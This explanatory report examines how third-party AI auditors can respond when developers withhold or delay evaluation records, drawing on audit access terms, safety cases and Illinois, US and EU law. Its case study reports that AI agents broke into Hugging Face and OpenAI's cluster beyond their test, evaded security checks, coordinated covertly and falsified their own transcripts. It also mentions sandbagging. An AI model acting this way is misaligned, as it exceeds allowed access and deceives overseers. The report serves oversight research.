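# Sanctions for Late or Withheld Evaluation Data in Third-Party AI Audits

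## AI audits, evaluation records and safety cases

A third-party AI audit is an outside check on a developer's claim that its AI model is safe. The developer usually runs the tests behind that claim and keeps the results, so the auditor depends on the developer's records. If those records arrive late, incomplete or not at all, the auditor must decide how much of the safety claim is still supported, and someone must decide whether to penalize the developer. Courts, financial auditors, trade authorities and drug regulators have rules for parties that fail to hand over evidence. AI auditing is too new to have many such rules, so most answers rely on analogies to those older fields, some of which fit better than others.

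Third-party AI auditing grew quickly in 2026. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Earlier that year, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gave the fullest account of what such an auditor should do. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" covers general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of developers, is more cautious, saying that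 third-party assessments may, "in appropriate contexts", help to confirm safety claims and complement the developer's own work.

### Who the auditors are and what they can demand

Most auditors of AI developers get their access by contract. Brundage and colleagues describe the usual contract as a bespoke agreement whose terms the public rarely sees, and which lets the developer substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A hired auditor can demand little beyond what its contract promises. One such auditor is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as an evaluator in September 2026 and will fund directly, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already ran a joint business group, the kind of tie that a group of evaluators opposed in an open letter.

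Embedded evaluators work inside the company, on its machines, for weeks or months. The categories overlap, since Accenture is both hired and embedded. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to a Reuters story, which NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three planned tiers, where investigations are narrow and the evaluator needs approval to publish.

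OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offers narrower terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit lab will have six weeks of access to a few models, selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents. Its staff may request more, and "OpenAI decides whether we get it". Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can withhold information from them for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The article is critical of OpenAI, and the magazine's parent organisation has sued the company. The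 blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but judged them well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

These evaluators did secure a right to discuss refusals publicly. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. An embedded evaluator can therefore publish the fact that it was refused a record, but it has no obvious way to compel the record's release.

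Government institutes also test models, often before release. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding safety issues that developers then fixed before launch. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), through which nine countries and the European Union are developing shared evaluation methods. An institute still needs an agreement with the developer or a statute to have a right to the developer's files. NPR writes that, without uniform rules, outside evaluators generally face "a lopsided power dynamic".

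### Which records an auditor needs

An evaluation record is anything that documents a test of a model. To check a claim of the form "our model cannot do X", an auditor would want at least the following:

- the identity of the model version under test, with its system prompt (the standing instructions it runs under), its tools, and whether its safety filters were on or off;
- the prompts or tasks, the scoring rule, and any tasks that the developer dropped;
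- the settings, including how many attempts the model had at each task and how much computing power it could use;
- full transcripts, with the model's raw chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out before an answer) where one exists;
- the score of every run, including failed, aborted and repeated ones;
- the internal decisions that followed, such as release checklists and escalation logs.

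A published score omits nearly all of this. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives an evaluation's precise conditions, and rarely shows whether the results generalise or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

The number of runs matters because a developer can choose which ones to report. Suppose, for illustration, that a model displays a dangerous capability in 30% of test runs, and that the runs are independent. If the developer commits to five runs in advance, there is about a 17% chance that all five will show no dangerous behaviour. If it makes ten runs and reports any five clean ones, the chance of having enough clean runs rises to about 95%. Either way, the published result would be five runs with no dangerous behaviour, and an auditor would need the records of the other five runs to distinguish the two cases.

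A model can score zero on a hacking test because it lacks the skill, a tool crashed, a safety filter blocked the attempt, or the model was sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability when under test. An auditor has to read the transcript to find out which of these happened.

A flawed method can undermine a result even when the numbers are reported honestly. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, none of which a reader could judge from the headline finding.

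Besides files, the evidence can include interviews and access to models. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, the non-public material consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. For METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participants (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) each provided access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

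Anthropic argues against publishing all evaluation material because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Even people who distrust developers have reason to accept this, since a full transcript of a successful biological weapons test is itself hazardous. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a post summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, likewise accepts that evaluators should hold back sensitive datasets of this kind. The compromise is to give auditors confidential access, and failing to provide it is so damaging because the public cannot check the withheld material themselves.

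### The safety case

Evaluation records matter because of the argument they support. In safety engineering, the standard form of that argument is the safety case. A safety case is usually defined as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and cites later uses in cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

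*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) breaks the definition of a safety case into four components. The argument must explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. The evidence must document how the developer assessed safety and make the assumptions explicit. The objective must be an outcome, that the system is safe enough, so proof that the developer used state-of-the-art tests does not meet it. The scope must state the conditions under which the argument holds.

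A safety case is structured like a tree, and engineers often draw it as one in a format called Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim, for instance that a model is safe to release, is at the top. Below it are narrower claims that together are meant to establish it, each resting on evidence such as test results. The argument consists of the reasons that connect one layer to the next. A missing record removes a piece of evidence, and the effect on the case depends on how the claims are connected. If the main claim needs every narrower claim to be true, the case fails when any one of them loses its support, but if some of the claims back up the others, it may survive in a weaker form.

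### The AI Assurance Levels

How much of such a case an auditor can verify depends on access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) draws on the professional standards of internal auditors to argue that an auditor without a minimum level of access can offer only limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues turn this idea into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access provided at the levels below it.

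| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the audit can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a small number of months | Queries to several model versions, with safety filters on or off; chain-of-thought outputs; written statements by the company; a limited amount of internal information | Capabilities that need sophisticated testing to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
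| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; safety cases; decision records; interviews across several teams | Problems in systems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; detailed logs; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion among several parties |
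| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000–$600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, but describe these figures as very uncertain. METR's access at Anthropic since October looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, though a level also depends on factors other than access.

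Late records are mainly a problem at AAL-2, where the auditor requests particular records, reproduces a sample of the developer's evaluations and checks for cherry-picked results. Missing records are noticeable at this level and make the audit harder. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts company statements without checking them, so it may never notice a missing test run. At AAL-3, the auditor already has continuous access to logs and seldom has to wait for records.

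The same paper warns of "abstraction errors", where an audit is right about the part it examined but wrong about the whole. An auditor might find a flagship product well controlled and miss a riskier internal model, or test a configuration that differs from the one customers use. An auditor who assumes a missing record affects only one part of the audit may be making the same kind of error. In a brief discussion of refusals, Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, meaning they should conclude that the missing material would have counted against the company. They also want a fair process for arbitrating disputes. Their proposal covers flat refusals, but it does not obviously cover a record that arrives two weeks late.

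### An invented example

Consider a developer that claims its new model is safe to release. Its safety case has three grounds:

- **Ground A:** five test runs show that the model lacks a certain dangerous capability.
- **Ground B:** the model's safeguards resist misuse.
- **Ground C:** monitoring would catch whatever gets through the safeguards.

On day 0 a third-party auditor asks for all the evaluation records behind the three grounds. The records are due on day 10. All of them arrive on time except those of the fifth run in ground A, which arrive on day 24. The developer plans to release the model on day 28.

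The auditor had expected to have the complete file for 18 days, but it has only four days with the data from the fifth run. Whether that is enough depends on how long the transcripts are and whether the auditor needs to repeat the test. The outside team that examined the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had so much material that it delegated much of its analysis to AI agents. The reason for the delay is unclear from the facts, which are consistent with a storage fault, a slow security review or a wish to hide a bad result.

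It is also unclear how much the other two grounds depend on the missing run. Grounds B and C have complete records, but if the model does have the dangerous capability, the safeguards and monitoring must prevent harm that ground A was supposed to rule out. Tests that looked sufficient for a harmless model may be too weak for this one. The missing run also raises the question of whether the other records can be trusted, since the same developer supplied all of them.

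Should the auditor disregard the fifth run, presume that it went badly, insist on more time, or decline to give an opinion? Should that remedy apply to the one run, to ground A, or to the whole safety case? And who may impose it, given that the auditor controls only its own opinion and the developer controls the release date?

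## What counts as withholding, delay or partial disclosure

The remedy depends partly on what happened to the fifth run. In the invented example, the developer had the record and delivered it two weeks late. It could instead have lost the transcript, never logged the run, or sent a file with the worst passages cut out. An auditor might not be able to tell some of these cases apart.

In this report, withholding means not producing a record that exists and falls within the auditor's request or right of access. Late disclosure means producing a requested or required record after its due date. A developer is therefore not withholding a test result it never had, or late with a record that had no due date. These limits mattered when outside researchers investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, because they had no right to see much of the evidence they lacked.

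### Seven kinds of gap

| Kind of gap | What happened | What the auditor can notice | What it usually cannot tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never made | The developer did not run the test, or ran it without logging it | The test plan calls for a result that nobody can find | Whether the developer avoided the test for fear of a bad result |
| Not kept | The developer or its systems deleted or overwrote the record | Missing run numbers; transcripts that stop midway | What the record contained; whether the deletion was routine |
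| Refused | The developer has the record and declines to produce it | The refusal and the stated reason | The contents; whether the stated reason is the real one |
| Late | The record arrives after its due date | The date of arrival | The cause of the delay; whether anyone edited the record in the meantime |
| Redacted | The record arrives with parts removed | The position and rough size of any marked cuts | What the cuts contained; whether there are unmarked ones |
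| Selectively sampled | The developer produces some of the records and leaves out others | A mismatch with an independent list of runs, if one exists | How the missing records differ from the ones produced |
| Misdescribed | The record is something other than what its label or cover note claims | Contradictions between the label and the contents | A false label that fits the contents |

A developer that says it has no copy of a requested file may never have made the record, may have lost it, or may be hiding it. These are failures of different duties (to test, to keep results, and to hand them over), and the developer may not have had all three. Other records can help the auditor tell these cases apart. Computing records might show that a job ran for six hours on a day for which no transcript exists, and a gap in a numbered series of runs suggests a deletion. Neither shows what the transcript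 contained. If the developer never ran the test, there may be no trace, and the auditor can only note that the developer's claim lacks support.

Marked redactions are easier to handle because the auditor knows where the gaps are. An unmarked redaction is closer to misdescription, since the developer presents part of a file as the whole.

Selective sampling, such as picking five clean runs out of ten, is harder to catch, because every file may be genuine, complete and on time. To detect it, the auditor needs either a list of all the runs from a source the developer did not filter or the right to draw the sample.

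Delay is better measured by how much working time the auditor has left with the record than by the date it arrived. Arrival dates are easy to check, but a million log entries that arrive on the last afternoon of an audit may meet the deadline and still be nearly useless.

### Materiality, fault and justification

Gaps of the same kind can differ in seriousness, depending on whether the record mattered, whether the developer was to blame, and whether the developer had a good reason.

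A record is material if seeing it could reasonably change the auditor's conclusion. This concept is borrowed by analogy from financial auditing. Materiality depends on the claim under audit. In the invented example, ground A rests on only five runs, so the transcript of the fifth run is material to it, but a second copy of that transcript is not. The materiality of a missing record is hard to judge because the auditor hasn't read it and can reason only from the type of record and its place in the safety case, while the developer may know exactly what it contains.

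Records can be missing, late or incomplete because of accident, carelessness or strategy. It is an accident when a storage system fails despite reasonable care. It is careless for a developer to have no retention policy, or to start its security review the day before the deadline. It is strategic for a developer to lose, delay or select records in order to affect the audit. All three can leave the same gap in the evidence, but the degree of fault affects how far to trust the remaining records. An accident that destroyed one transcript is little reason to doubt the others, whereas a developer that hid one bad result may well have hidden more. An auditor rarely has direct evidence of intent, but it can check whether the developer was using the record internally while the auditor waited for it, whether the delays mostly affected unfavourable results, and what the developer did once it learned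 of the gap.

Developers usually justify withholding data by citing trade secrets, privacy, security or dangerous information. Giving the auditor confidential access resolves most of these concerns. If the developer objects even to the auditor seeing the data, a narrower arrangement may be enough, such as letting the auditor read the file on the developer's premises or examine a sample with a member of staff. A good reason for withholding a record may excuse the developer from a penalty, but the auditor still doesn't have the record, and the reason is not evidence that the model is safe.

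### The METR and Redwood investigation

After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to some of the records. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they asked for, what they received and when. The parallel with an audit is imperfect because they were investigating an incident and had no safety case to check. But their main material was transcripts of agents taking a test, which are evaluation records in the ordinary sense.

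The agreement of July 29 limited the work to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate to a significant extent?
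7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. It also left out three topics that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI set the period at June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later.

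The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They could describe the general scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the published report.

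The plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, which brought the total to six days. A timeline appendix records what the investigators had on each visit and what they could conclude from it.

| Visit | Records available | State of the findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 29–31 | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 reconstructed entries from a message board that the agents used; on request, about 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries | No confident conclusions, because the team did not know how complete the data were or how OpenAI had put them together |
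| August 5–6 | The same set of about 285 transcripts, with explanations of how OpenAI chose them | A better account of the agents' reasoning about ethical limits and of the kinds of message they sent; still great uncertainty about how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | A further set of 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first, for a total of about 1,300 | A chronology of the agents' large joint projects; the discovery that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

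OpenAI had assembled the set of about 285 by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domains. This is a sensible way to find transcripts of a break-in, but it can miss agents that contributed in other ways. The investigators did not learn how OpenAI had selected the set until the second visit.

The investigators could measure how much was missing because they also had the message board, a separate record of the same events. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found 15 about the attack but could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, the team checked a new sample of 100 messages against the larger set of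 transcripts. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and believed it had the agents responsible for six more. Without the message board, the investigators would have had about 285 genuine transcripts and no comparable way to discover that most of the activity was missing from them.

The same investigation produced most of the other kinds of gap:

- **Never made.** The agents expected an automated check of whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. The investigators understood that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so it had no results to hand over.
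- **Not kept.** System resets wiped an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity after they joined the message board. OpenAI also copied the board only on July 20, when agents had already gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out.
- **Refused.** The team could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not use it either.
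- **Redacted.** OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign otherwise. The redactions were in the published report.
- **Misdescribed.** At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained commands or outputs that the agents had faked.

The faked entries do not fit neatly into categories borrowed from courts, because OpenAI appears to have handed over accurate copies of records that the system under investigation had falsified. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests, though it acknowledged that it might have missed better fakes. An auditor of AI agents therefore has to check whether either the developer or the model altered a record.

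Late disclosure in the strict sense is harder to find, because nobody had set a due date. The full message board arrived late on the last day of the first visit, which left very little time to use it. On the night of August 3, the investigators sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader datasets and said they were happy to continue without them if they could describe the limits of the data they had. OpenAI chose that option, saying that reconstructing the complete data would take substantial additional time. The broader set arrived 12 days after the proposal.

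### How much the later records mattered

The later records were material to at least two of the seven questions, those on collaboration and concealment. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With a nearly complete set of records, they could see which agents wrote and read which messages, and reconstruct the joint projects from that. They could also estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack, which 285 transcripts could not have shown because each covers one agent's run. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying their transcripts. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view "changed in big ways" over the six days.

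Besides the new transcripts, the team had two more days, a new search aimed specifically at tampering, and permission to process 400 million tokens (small units of text) per minute, ten times the original limit. Wijk and colleagues added the tampering search because follow-up work on an earlier search for deception had found examples that the search missed. It is therefore unclear how much the discovery depended on the new records and how much on better analysis of the data.

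The delay still affected the report after the records arrived. All the graphs and most of the analysis use the full set, but the team did not have time to redo everything. The report's finding that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended comes from searches of 10–30 transcripts. Its account of how agents evaded security checks relies on examples from the smaller set, because the investigators could not read much of the new analysis in time.

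The short time was also one reason the team relied on AI analysis, since many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A human team with several months could have checked more of this work by hand.

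### Fault and reasons at OpenAI

The investigators did not allege bad faith. They described OpenAI as "very forthcoming" in answering questions and sharing additional data, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. This praise should be treated with some caution, because they admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced judgment calls in the drafting, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

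OpenAI's conduct mostly supports the favourable reading. Its own investigation was still under way, so its staff were also learning which transcripts mattered. When the team suspected that the first set was incomplete, OpenAI checked a larger sample, confirmed the suspicion and invited the team back. A company trying to pass off a partial set as complete would have had little reason to do that. The decision after August 3 is harder to interpret. OpenAI said that the complete data would take substantial additional time, yet by August 12 it had collected a larger set. That set was narrower than the one in the proposal, and nine days may have counted as "substantial" during an emergency, but a reluctant developer could have produced the same sequence of dates.

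In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for METR. Korbak said the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The dismissals are not evidence that OpenAI withheld records in the summer, but auditors will find it harder to learn which records exist if employees believe that helping an auditor could get them fired.

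OpenAI's usual reason for redactions was intellectual property. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. At the start of the published report, they state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This gives readers some protection because the investigators had read the redacted passages and could judge their importance, but they could not give the same assurance about records they had never seen.

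Security is a plausible reason for locking away a model that has just helped to break into another company. Without the model, however, the team could read what the agents had done but could not test what they would do under other conditions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR holds that for a thorough investigation, investigators must be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data.

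Elsewhere the two sides found workable substitutes. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct the time of every agent action, but it retrieved exact times for 20 actions, which the team used to check its own estimates. The team worked directly with only the 1.2 million entries that looked like messages. It examined the other roughly 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like intentional communication.

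Redaction terms have varied between engagements. For a 2025 review of OpenAI's methods for testing an open model, METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its text for OpenAI's approval. In a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which began in July 2026, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo Research's terms from November, as quoted by thezvi, are better because they let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal attestation, or independent confirmation, before it can publish anything based on conversations with employees,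 but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

### The critics of the terms

Most of the public criticism concerned the terms of the review. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had set them itself, restricted the review to roughly the week of the breach and allowed only a few days on site. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". The more important part he had in mind was the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by Platformer, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster between July 13 and 19. Those events began as the agreed period under review ended.

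Some commenters on an online forum were harsher. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse future access. Another objected to using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack it had taken part in. A third defended OpenAI, pointing out that the company had twice let the team return when the team's access proved insufficient. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejected the appeal to intellectual property. She told the newspaper that reviewers get access to nuclear and aviation systems, even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property.

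Much of this criticism is persuasive, but little of it describes withholding. The records from July 14 to 19 existed and may have been highly material, but the agreement did not cover them, so OpenAI had no duty to produce them. Fortune also reported on an earlier episode, involving OpenAI's agents and a German wiki, that the company had apparently chosen not to disclose. An auditor cannot request records of an event it doesn't know about. If penalties applied only to withholding and late disclosure, a developer could avoid them by agreeing to a narrow scope with no deadlines.

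## What current laws and audit agreements provide

A developer that negotiates its own audit can keep deadlines and penalties out of the agreement. A statute can remove that choice by giving the auditor a right to the records and letting a regulator fine the developer for withholding them. Illinois has created such a right, but its fines may not cover violations of it. The European Union can impose much larger fines for missing records, but under its AI Act these apply to requests from the European Commission, not to those from an auditor the developer has hired. A bill in the US Congress would impose a daily fine for violating the auditor's right of access.

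### Illinois: a right of access without a clear penalty

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Starting January 1, 2028, every "large frontier developer" must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. These are developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

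An Illinois auditor must get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the state's act. The developer may forbid copying and note-taking, or make the auditor read the files on the developer's premises, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but the act gives no ground for refusing a necessary record altogether. The auditor would therefore be in a stronger position than the embedded evaluators at OpenAI, because OpenAI can withhold material from them for intellectual property reasons.

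Which records are "reasonably necessary" depends on what the auditor has to check. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with Section 10 and does not have to decide whether a model is safe. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. Evaluation records should usually qualify because Section 10 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor can hardly tell whether a summary is misleading without seeing the test runs behind it. A developer could argue that the auditor needs to confirm only that an assessment took place and that a summary appeared, but that would not check compliance with the ban.

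The act sets no deadline for access. In the invented example, where the transcripts of the fifth run arrive on day 24 instead of day 10, the auditor would have to argue that access too late to be useful does not count as access. That argument would be good if the transcripts had arrived on the last evening of the audit, but it is weaker when the auditor still has four days. The act also has no general requirement that developers keep their evaluation records, although they must keep the audit report and anything they redact from published documents.

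Section 25 lists the conduct for which a large frontier developer can be liable to a civil penalty:

- failing to publish or transmit a compliant document that the act requires;
- making a false or misleading statement that Section 10 forbids;
- failing to have a third party perform the required audit;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. The act creates no private right of action, so an auditor cannot sue under it over a refused record. The list does not include denial of access.

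### Whether an audit starved of records counts as an audit

The attorney general could try to treat a denial of access as a failure to have the audit performed. The wording gives this reading some support, because section 25 refers to an audit "as required by subsection (d)", and subsection (d) contains the right of access. An audit without the necessary materials is therefore arguably not the one the act requires. The same subsection requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which it cannot do without access to the developer's materials. If hiring an auditor were enough to comply, a developer could withhold everything from the auditor without penalty.

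The developer's lawyers would reply that the legislature listed five kinds of breach and left this one out. Courts often treat an omission from a list as deliberate and tend to read penalty provisions narrowly. The developer could also produce a signed report by a qualified firm and argue that a third party had performed an audit, even if a limited one.

The act is too new for a court to have settled the question, and the answer may depend on how much data is missing. If the developer refused nearly everything, the attorney general should have the better case, because otherwise a developer could defeat the audit by withholding data. If one transcript out of thousands arrived two weeks late, it would be hard to argue that no audit took place. The developer would therefore probably owe no penalty under this provision for the late fifth run. A developer that handed over every clean run and refused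 every failed one would be a harder case.

Other items on the list might also apply when an auditor doesn't receive the data it needs. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and the act prescribes the report's contents. If missing records prevent the auditor from completing a required part, the developer has no compliant report to publish. Another possible basis for a sanction is the developer's framework, which must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If it promises them complete evaluation records, refusing to provide those records breaches the framework. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks that make no such promise.

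The auditor also has some leverage, because its lead auditor must sign the report and certify the results before the developer has the audit it needs. This leverage is limited because the developer can look for a less demanding firm, and the act does not require it to explain why it changed auditors.

The attorney general may also have trouble finding out about a refusal. The auditor must describe the information it reviewed but need not list what it requested and did not receive. The attorney general gets a redacted copy of the report, and the permitted redactions apply even to a special request for access. The act protects employees who work on the risk of safety incidents if they report a violation to the state, but it gives outside auditors no equivalent protection and allows the developer to bind them to confidentiality.

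### How much the ban on false statements adds

The Illinois General Assembly also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban is not limited to public statements, so it seems to cover what a developer tells its auditor.

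This would catch some of the worst forms of partial disclosure. Suppose a developer runs a test for help with biological weapons ten times, gives the auditor five clean runs and calls them the complete set. It has made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, even though every file is genuine. Labeling an edited transcript as the original would be similarly misleading. In the invented example, much would depend on whether the developer assured the auditor on day 10 that the file was complete.

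By contrast, a developer that admits it has a record but declines to produce it has told the truth, and one that misses a deadline may have made no statement. The ban also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which could protect a developer whose logging system had dropped runs without anyone noticing. The ban therefore fills only the part of the gap that involves deception. Oddly, a developer may run less legal risk by openly refusing to hand over a bad result than by handing over a misleading selection.

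### The FRONTIER Act bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Representative Jay Obernolte, would close several of these gaps. The July 22, 2026, text would create two kinds of outside review. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need continuing assessment by an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed private body that would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate and whether the developer had followed them.

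The bill would give both kinds of reviewer a right to "timely access" to the necessary materials, records, personnel and systems. Delay could therefore be a breach, although the bill does not define "timely". For the licensed bodies, the bill would also require the developer's confidentiality rules to be reasonable and narrowly tailored.

A developer that denied access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who had opted into the scheme could sue for the penalty and an injunction. A licensed body could refer a refusal to them directly. If a court decided that timely access to the fifth run ended on day 10, a 14-day delay would expose the developer to penalties of up to $14 million, but a court could also decide that a 14-day delay was timely.

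The bill gives the licensed bodies their own reasons to insist on complete records. Their reports must describe any material limit on scope, access or information, and a responsible officer must certify that the report omits nothing material. A body that verified a model from incomplete records would also risk its licence, which the Commerce Department would have to revoke if models the body had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The body could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

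The annual compliance audit has fewer safeguards. Its reporting requirements closely follow those in Illinois, and the report does not have to identify records that the auditor was refused. The bill's ban on false statements is also narrower, covering only knowing falsehoods in the reports that developers publish when they release or substantially modify a model. If the bill passed, it could also affect Illinois, because the state act lets developers comply through a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent.

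### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against providers of these models on August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' duties began to apply. The AI Office, part of the Commission, handles most of the enforcement.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documentation that providers must draw up and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must specify the information, set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must supply what the Commission requests.

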